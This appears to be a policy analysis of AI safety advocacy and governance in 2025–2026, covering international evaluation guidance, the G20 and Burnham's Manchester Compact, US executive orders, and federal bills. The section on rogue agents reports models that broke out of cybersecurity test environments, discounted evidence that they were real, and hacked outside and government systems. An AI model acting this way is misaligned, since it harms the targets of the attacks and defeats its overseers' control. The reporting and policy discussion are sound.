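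Serena Oduro feared that the network could not function if its American member wanted to dominate it. It has functioned so far, perhaps because its members chose to work on AI evaluation, where their interests rarely conflict. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping logs and "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Elicitation matters for safety because a tester who fails to draw out a model's full abilities may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

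Individual members published guidance too:

- **Singapore:** how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions instead of only the model inside it.
- **Canada:** how evaluators can be open about their methods while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.
- **France:** how evaluators with little time or money should choose their tests, starting with the decision the results are meant to inform.

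Auditors could use this work under laws such as the one Illinois passed in 2026. But the guidance doesn't require any developer to accept a test or any government to act on the result. The network kept the technical part of the safety agenda and left decisions about binding rules to its members.

### The search for a coalition

Those rules would be stronger if several countries adopted them together. Some advocates therefore hope for a coalition of middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China.

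In one of the more prominent proposals, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI under which humans would keep responsibility for decisions. He made the proposal at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. India, Australia and Canada also formed a technology alliance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*. Trump boycotted the summit, and Deccan Herald noted that Modi's proposal went against the US rejection of centralized international control.

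The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* described an opportunity for other countries to lead while the United States stayed away. The meetings of 2026 suggest those countries did not agree on a direction. The table draws on Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) and The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

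| Meeting in 2026 | Main result | What it did about severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| G7 in Évian, June | Nine declarations, including one on children's safety online | Discussed sharing information about incidents; leaders' texts did not mention the G7's 2023 process |
| Pax Silica in Washington, June | 35 countries backed a pro-growth approach to AI | Concentrated on securing supplies of chips and minerals |
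| UN dialogue in Geneva, July | First AI forum for all 193 members | Heard from a scientific panel that methods of control lag behind capabilities |
| World AI Conference in Shanghai, July | 29 countries agreed to set up a new organization proposed by China | Included security governance in an action plan |
| G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, September | Every member endorsed principles against creating new AI regulators | Left disagreements over safety unresolved |

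In the UN consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, most kinds of participants ranked safety first. Only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with obtaining and using AI. This is a problem for anyone hoping to build a safety coalition. A country with few chips and no major developer may see missing out on AI as a more urgent danger than losing control of it.

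Companies had easier access to some of these meetings than safety groups did. At Évian, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms had a working lunch with the G7 leaders. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the summit to call for a US-led AI coalition, and Canada agreed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Such a coalition would be very different from one meant to work without the United States.

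ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain without waiting for other countries, restrict the technologies leading up to it, and begin British-led talks on an international agreement. The ban would have little direct effect on the American companies closest to building superintelligence, so the plan depends on persuading other countries to follow.

### What leverage the allies have

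Allies could try to influence American developers through their own markets. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and it could choose to apply those rules everywhere, as it could with California's.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). The EU delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, by 16 months, but the powers over general-purpose models mattered more to safety groups concerned with frontier models.

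Chips are the other possible source of leverage. The industry depends on Taiwan's TSMC and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle demand safety conditions in return for supplying the industry, but they also depend on the United States for security and trade, and American companies are the industry's biggest customers.

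The objection to both arguments is that the leading developers are American. The UN panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* observed that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries with none. A developer can also respond to strict foreign rules by offering its best models only at home.

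The events of June 2026 support this reply. Anthropic offered the EU access to its Mythos model after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a letter from Lutnick had put Anthropic's two newest models under export controls for all foreigners, including those living in the United States. Washington later reversed itself, but the episode showed Europe that the US government could cut off its access with almost no notice.

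European leaders were already worried about relying on American technology, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, described allies as "spooked". Yet two weeks after Lutnick's letter, the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, Washington's partnership on AI supply chains. If these governments thought control over chipmaking gave them leverage, they did not use it then to ask for safety rules.

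The shock could even make safety rules less likely, because a government afraid of falling behind may be reluctant to restrict its own developers. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, pointed to other countries' growing ambitions for "AI sovereignty", the ability to rely on their own systems. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's British campaign, said she wants both heavy investment in British AI and official recognition of superintelligence as a threat (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). These aims are compatible if Britain builds only limited systems.

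The UK AISI has more modest influence, which comes from its expertise. American companies let it test leading models before release, and it helps them find security flaws. The testing gives Britain information that few other governments have. However, the companies could stop cooperating, and the institute can't block a release.

### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham tried to turn that expertise into an international agreement. In September 2026 he said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to act as an honest broker on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact".

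The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Openness:** Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** Outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
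- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first makes loss of control a main reason for international action, after several Washington groups had moved it to the back of their documents or left it out. The middle two resemble what safety groups had won or sought in American states.

Burnham relied heavily on a letter from the UK AISI dated November 29. The institute had earlier found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster (Woollacott, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, 2026). The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more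 powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham said AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare department.

He hopes G20 members will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. The UK AISI is to publish draft standards before the group's December 2026 meeting in Miami. The obvious obstacle is Trump. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", ABC News reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The G20 works by consensus, so one large member can block an agreement or leave it with little content.

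That September, all the members, including Britain, had also backed the American principles against new AI regulators. The compact could be consistent with those principles, because existing institutes could run the independent checks. But those checks would probably be voluntary, like the testing that the UK AISI and CAISI already do.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the Willing' for AI", 2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, compares the plan for a coalition to Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. It lists China's ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and warnings from technology companies among the difficulties. A smaller coalition would be easier to form, but one without the United States would lack the government with authority over most leading developers.

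Safety organizations' part in the compact is hard to establish. Burnham's announcement describes conversations with the UK AISI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and a planned call with Sam Altman of OpenAI. It mentions no advocacy group. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office but gives no date, so the briefing may have taken place under Burnham's predecessor.

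ControlAI's supporters had asked for something similar before the announcement. More than 125 British lawmakers had backed its campaign by July, and one of them wrote in PoliticsHome that AI safety "must form part of our presidency" of the G20. The campaign may have made the subject easier for Burnham to take up, but the UK AISI's evidence, the attack on the welfare department and the year's other hacking incidents gave him strong reasons to do so regardless.

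The compact also includes much less than ControlAI wants. Burnham wants humans to keep control of AI, but his four guardrails do not require developers to stop if they can't show that they have control. His government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). ControlAI wants Britain to pass its ban first, then use it to start negotiations.

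## The return of federal oversight in 2026

Burnham's compact would need American support, and the Trump administration had resumed testing frontier models months before he proposed it. At the start of 2026 the White House was mainly trying to stop states from regulating AI, but by December it had set a deadline for six companies to hire outside safety auditors. Safety groups had been asking for federal testing since before Trump took office, but officials started to pay attention only when a new Anthropic model proved very good at hacking.

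### Mythos and the May testing agreements

In March 2026 the White House released a National AI Legislative Framework, as Trump's December order against state AI laws had required. According to the consulting firm EY, the order had promised a "minimally burdensome" federal framework. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and working mostly on preempting state laws.

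In April, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model can find very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time hackers need to prepare an attack. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of such flaws. Defenders can use the same ability to repair their systems, but only if they get the model before attackers have something similar.

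Early in May, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate their models before and after release. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Mythos was about a month old, so CAISI had probably done most of this work before anyone in the White House was worried about Mythos. Federal testing had never stopped, but in May it reached more companies and senior officials began to defend it in public.

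Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went furthest, telling Fox Business that the White House was considering an order under which companies would release models "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so Hassett was describing something close to the permits that the Center for AI Policy had wanted.

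Some experts were wary, including Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who told Goldman that evaluations could become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". She had some reason for concern, since the administration had labeled Anthropic a national security threat after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. A government that tests models in secret could treat a company it dislikes more harshly than others.

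### The order that Trump called off

Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21 with technology executives beside him in the Oval Office. Three days earlier, his populist allies had published their letter asking for mandatory government approval of dangerous models. He canceled the event, telling reporters that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China, Newsday reported. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

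Trump signed a new version of the AI executive order on June 2 without a ceremony. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described it as scaled down, but Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) called it nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22.

The lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identified two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order allows up to 30 and gives the commerce secretary a role in the consultations. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Sacks and the companies had therefore cut the government's maximum time with each model by two-thirds but had not stopped the testing program.

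### How the June order works

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about cybersecurity. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
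2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order end when a model is released to trusted partners, so the public might get it considerably later. Several news reports instead described the period as a wait before public release. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

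Every step depends on the developer's consent. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance", and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that it doesn't compel companies to share information. Biden's order required companies to share information, but only their own test results. Trump's order lets officials examine the model themselves if the developer agrees, which gives them better evidence. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell whether a company has failed to submit a model that it should have submitted.

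The order covers only hacking. In 2025, IAPS and ARI had asked the government to test for biological dangers too, and IAPS had also listed deception and scheming. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* noted that the order doesn't specify what happens if officials find a model unacceptably risky.

The order also doesn't name CAISI, the center that ARI and others had spent more than a year defending. The NSA director makes the main decision, and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the offices consulted. The order may have been a victory for government testing, but it was a much smaller one for CAISI, which safety groups had wanted to do the testing.

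The export controls that cut Europe off from Anthropic's newest models followed ten days later and closely resembled licensing. One of those models was Fable 5, which is in the same class as Mythos. Bullock explains that the controls amounted in practice to an order to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether. He took no position on whether the danger justified the decision, but he objected that officials had been caught by surprise and had used a legally questionable power, written for other purposes, that gave the company no due process. He thought Congress should provide a better legal authority.

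### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, two members of the House released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They were Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state laws. Trahan wrote that she came to support the bill because of Mythos.

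The draft would have made CAISI permanent, moved it out of NIST and authorized $100 million a year for it. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as California requires. CAISI would also have licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check how well companies managed catastrophic risk.

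Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought these audits would work better than the ones Illinois requires. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. He expected auditors to compete by causing their customers the least trouble. CAISI, by contrast, could set minimum requirements, police conflicts of interest and take away an auditor's license. But he also found a large gap in the draft, because a company that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the findings.

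In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois while still letting state attorneys general enforce the new standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

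Bullock argued that courts would probably read the clause much more broadly. The draft defined development to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe to deploy. Judges interpreting similar clauses have often looked at what a state law does in practice. In one case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, the draft could have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state rules on children's chatbots that companies can follow only by changing how they train their models. It would also have stopped states from responding to AI's capabilities between 2027 and 2029.

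Safety groups' reactions depended on how they weighed the draft's rules for developers against its preemption of state laws. ARI had started running advertisements in Massachusetts against preemption days before the draft came out, and Brad Carson called its preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that safety groups favored the measure, which fits their comments on its rules for developers better than those on preemption.

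Carson's position had hardened. In July 2025 he had objected to freezing state laws "without a serious replacement". The June 2026 draft offered one, at least for the frontier laws, but he rejected it because it would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". But Bullock expected an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community to support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the three state frontier laws.

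On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explained that the bill would have overridden state rules only on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure by frontier developers. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bill "meaningfully better" than the earlier draft, and Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, still wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

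These comments come from *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that collected praise for the bill, so they are a poor guide to general opinion. The release does not quote ARI, the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety.

### Rogue agents and the letter of September 16

That summer, AI agents broke into real computer systems. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Nextgov, a government technology news site, reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the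 Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

Mythos had alarmed officials because a criminal or a foreign government might misuse it. In Anthropic's cases, nobody had told the models to attack a real company, so the cases were evidence for loss of control, the danger that safety groups had found hardest to present as a security issue.

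House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, members of both parties were preparing a safety bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had his own safety bill, but senators expected none of these three proposals to advance soon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

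On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked that any federal framework at least set binding safety standards for advanced AI; require independent auditors to examine models before companies deploy them, including internally; and leave states free to go further than Congress.

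ARI had used very different language and asked for much less in its 2025 statements, including its comment on the AI Action Plan.

| | ARI in 2025 | The September 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Biological and cyber weapons in the hands of terrorists or hostile states | "Substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" |
| Loss of control | One mention of "human control" | Recent incidents of models "escaping human oversight" |
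| Rules for developers | Mostly voluntary, with safeguards required of companies that took federal money | Mandatory standards set by the government |
| Outside testing | A better-funded AISI working with companies | Mandatory independent audits |
| State laws | No freeze "without a serious replacement" | A federal floor that states can exceed |
| China | A rival in chips and research | Not mentioned |

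The difference is partly due to the kind of document. In March 2025, ARI was responding to a White House request for input on how to achieve AI dominance. In September 2026, it was writing to senators with nineteen other organizations, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose views also shaped the text. But ARI chose to sign and publish a letter that mentioned existential risk. As recently as February, it had endorsed the Senate's CAISI bill in the language of a global race, without mentioning risk.

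The letter also explains the change, saying that "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblowers' accounts require a strong response, and that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". ARI could now cite events that senators had read about in the news instead of asking them to trust a forecast.

A broad range of groups signed the letter about existential risk, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, signed as an individual, although MIRI wants to halt frontier development and the letter calls only for regulating it. The letter described its demands as a "minimum threshold", which made it easier for him to sign.

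### A voluntary accord

Thirteen days later, on September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The letter had called this method inadequate. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls an "era of super intelligence".

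Trump then announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported. When it started work in mid-October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord" (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and control standards and board reviews are to follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

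The 2025 AI Action Plan did not include the audits CAIP requested, so even voluntary audits are a considerable change. But Bullock's worry about Illinois applies at least as strongly here. If companies pick their own auditors and no regulator sets standards for those auditors, an auditor who finds serious problems may lose the customer.

### Three bills in December

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills that would make oversight mandatory. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

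| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Compliance with safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
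| Power to block dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the requests in the September letter, and it is the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of AI research. The second requirement would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

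Jacobs presented the act as a response to incidents that summer in which companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy represents Utah, where the White House had helped defeat a frontier AI bill in February, and she stressed that the act would leave her state room to set its own safeguards.

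The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

It also has only one Republican sponsor, and the revised FRONTIER Act has none. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. For years he had wanted federal law to override state law, and the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. Safety groups got the change they had demanded, but the bill may have become harder to pass. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override a veto.

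Anthropic, the safety groups' richest ally, does not fully support them. In July, it called for governments to be able to block dangerous models. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under current law.

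### Events or preparation

The simplest explanation for the return of federal oversight is that AI models became dangerous enough to force it. Transformer argued that even officials who hate regulation will regulate once a model clearly threatens national security, and concluded that "what the models could do" mattered more than the access opponents of regulation had to Trump.

The June order fits this explanation well. It came less than two months after the Mythos preview and covers only the kind of danger that Mythos demonstrated. If the groups' proposals had shaped the order, it would probably cover biological weapons too, since the groups had been asking for that for over a year. Sen. Ted Cruz, who had blocked the bill to authorize AISI in 2024, began urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk" only after Trump acted.

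Still, "inevitable" is too strong a word for the return of federal oversight. A few phone calls were apparently enough to delay the order and shorten the government's access, so the outcome depended on who could reach the president. Officials also need a policy after a shock but may not have one ready. They had nothing suitable prepared when they imposed export controls on Fable 5, for example.

In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan could publish a 269-page draft so soon after Mythos because they had been negotiating for months and could borrow from existing texts. Bullock found that they had taken some of the transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored that law, so this is the clearest case of safety groups' earlier work reaching a federal draft, although the law also followed the advice of Governor Newsom's experts.

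The provisions on CAISI have a similar history. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces them to the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that ARI had supported. ARI helped keep that proposal under consideration, but there is no evidence that it wrote the text. The evidence of influence is weaker for the licensed auditors, which resemble CAIP's 2025 proposal but have other advocates too, including Fathom. Mandatory testing also had support in Congress before Mythos. In 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

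The groups' influence on preemption is easier to see. The June draft would have overridden every state law on AI development, the July bill limited preemption to three subjects, and the December version leaves stronger state laws in place. Rep. Lori Trahan's office attributed the July changes to seven weeks of feedback from outside groups. Child safety advocates had also objected, but the sponsors consulted Encode and the auditing institute, among others, and both said publicly that the bill had improved.

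It is harder to judge how much difference CAISI made. Because it had survived 2025, the government already had staff, agreements and dozens of completed evaluations when Mythos appeared, which probably made the May agreements quicker to reach. But the White House then put the NSA in charge of deciding which models to worry about, so the White House might have set up a similar program without CAISI.

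Events therefore explain most of the federal oversight that existed in December 2026, which was voluntary and run by the executive branch. The safety groups' preparation is visible mainly in the bills, none of which Congress had passed.

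## Was the repositioning pragmatic or a dilution?

Events may have done most to bring back federal oversight in 2026, but people disagree about whether the safety groups were right to adapt to the Trump administration before then. Defenders say the groups kept useful proposals alive under a government that didn't want to hear about safety. Critics, many of them inside the AI safety movement, say the groups neglected people whom AI already harms, left officials uninformed about the worst danger, or made themselves harder to trust.

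### Changes of wording, priority and belief

A group may have changed how it describes its proposals without changing the proposals themselves. Even if it now asks for less, it may still hold all its earlier beliefs.

| What changed | How to recognize it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same request appears under a new name | IAPS's "AI Center of Excellence", which would have done AISI's work |
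| Priority | A request shrinks or disappears, though the group still holds the view behind it | ARI left out its request for a law establishing AISI in March 2025, then made it again in 2026 |
| Belief | The group keeps its milder position even when it could safely ask for more | No clear example among the safety groups |

Most of the changes in 2025 were in wording and priorities. Some of the changes in priority were also dilution, because they weakened what the organizations asked for. IAPS weakened its request on outside testing, and CAIP left the power to block a release out of its request.

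A group's beliefs are harder to observe, but what it said once the pressure eased is good evidence of them. IAPS staff wrote about "critical AGI risks" as soon as the AI Action Plan gave them an opportunity, and ARI signed a letter about existential risk in September 2026. Both groups probably still held their earlier beliefs, which would mean they spent part of 2025 not saying what worried them most.

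### The case for adapting

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, defends adapting within limits. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes three paths for advocates. They can try to raise political interest in AI safety with better arguments. They can accept the current level of interest and look for policies that reduce AI risk while serving some other goal. Or they can prepare proposals for when interest rises.

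She insists that any overlap with other goals be genuine, and rejects attempts to "shoehorn in" safety policies under false pretenses. One of her examples is AI-assisted vaccine development, which protects people against engineered pathogens and also appeals to a government that wants growth. Another is government capacity to monitor AI, which helps officials follow both the technology and its dangers.

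Location checks for chips pass her test because they help the government catch smugglers now and could later help it verify an international agreement. It is less clear that the CAIS Action Fund's request for reports from frontier developers passes. The Fund listed the request under "deterrence", but reports from American companies to their own government would do little to deter China.

Whittlestone also expected that a "stunning new capability" or a high-profile failure might revive interest, and wanted blueprints ready for that moment. Claude Mythos was such a capability, and the June 2026 House draft borrowed from California's SB 53. But the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, admits in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that it tried to use the attention around Mythos and was too slow.

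Whittlestone writes that advocates would ideally follow all three paths at once, with different organizations coordinating their work. Under this approach, adapting doesn't mean giving up on persuasion, as some critics think it does. But the approach works only if enough groups still make the blunt argument, and CAIP, one of the few in Washington that did, shut down in June 2025.

### Harms that a security focus leaves out

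Researchers at Data & Society and AI Now object that security framing excludes harms that don't threaten the state. Serena Oduro expected CAISI to neglect research on discrimination, but noted in Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* that some harms to individuals, such as child sexual abuse images, still get attention. Kate Brennan, AI Now's associate director, complained that a House task force's report described bias and worker dislocation but centered on national security and energy.

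When Britain dropped bias from its AI institute's remit, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that failing to act on such risks could turn the public against AI, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

This dispute is older than Trump's second term. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) describes a letter that it, AI Now, the American Civil Liberties Union and others sent to Biden's commerce secretary, insisting that AISI address existing harms. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, had objected that even the groups' old term, "safety", was too narrow. He feared that activists would end up demanding audits and risk assessments when they should be challenging surveillance and the decline of workers' power.

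Most safety groups can reply that they never worked mainly on discrimination, so they had little to drop, and that rights groups such as CDT kept raising the issue. There is also some evidence that warnings about catastrophe don't crowd out other concerns. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. But these experiments measured public opinion, and Oduro's complaint is about what governments choose to study.

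The moratorium fight suggests the repositioning was pragmatic, since ARI and Encode helped save all the state AI laws at risk, including those on software that screens job applicants. But Encode's move from algorithmic bias toward bioweapons supports the critics' charge of dilution. That charge is therefore fair to Encode and to the British government, but less so to IAPS, which had always concentrated on frontier AI.

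The AI Now Institute also doubts that security framing improves security. Its *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that talk of an arms race and existential risk helps justify the military's hasty use of unreliable AI. The CAIS Action Fund's call for offensive cyber capabilities is open to this criticism. The additional testing that IAPS and ARI both requested would do more to expose unreliable systems.

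Data & Society has since moved toward economic issues. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) connects its work on AI governance to insecure jobs, the cost of living and climate change. FLI's declaration, which unions signed, suggests that safety groups can form alliances on some of these issues without framing them as matters of security.

### Whether officials understood loss of control

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), argued that Britain's renamed institute would cover only harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an airplane while ignoring whether the airplane is safe. CAIP didn't mind the new name and told Americans not to waste time debating it, so long as their own institute kept studying dangers in the systems themselves.

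MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thinks that substitute concerns lead to the wrong remedies. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he argues that policies against deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism won't stop a company from building superintelligence. MIRI favors a much stronger remedy, in which governments build the ability to halt dangerous AI work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every other scenario it considers.

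CeSIA's head adds that a recommendation adopted without its rationale is "brittle". When it becomes inconvenient, nobody in government can defend it because nobody knows what it was for.

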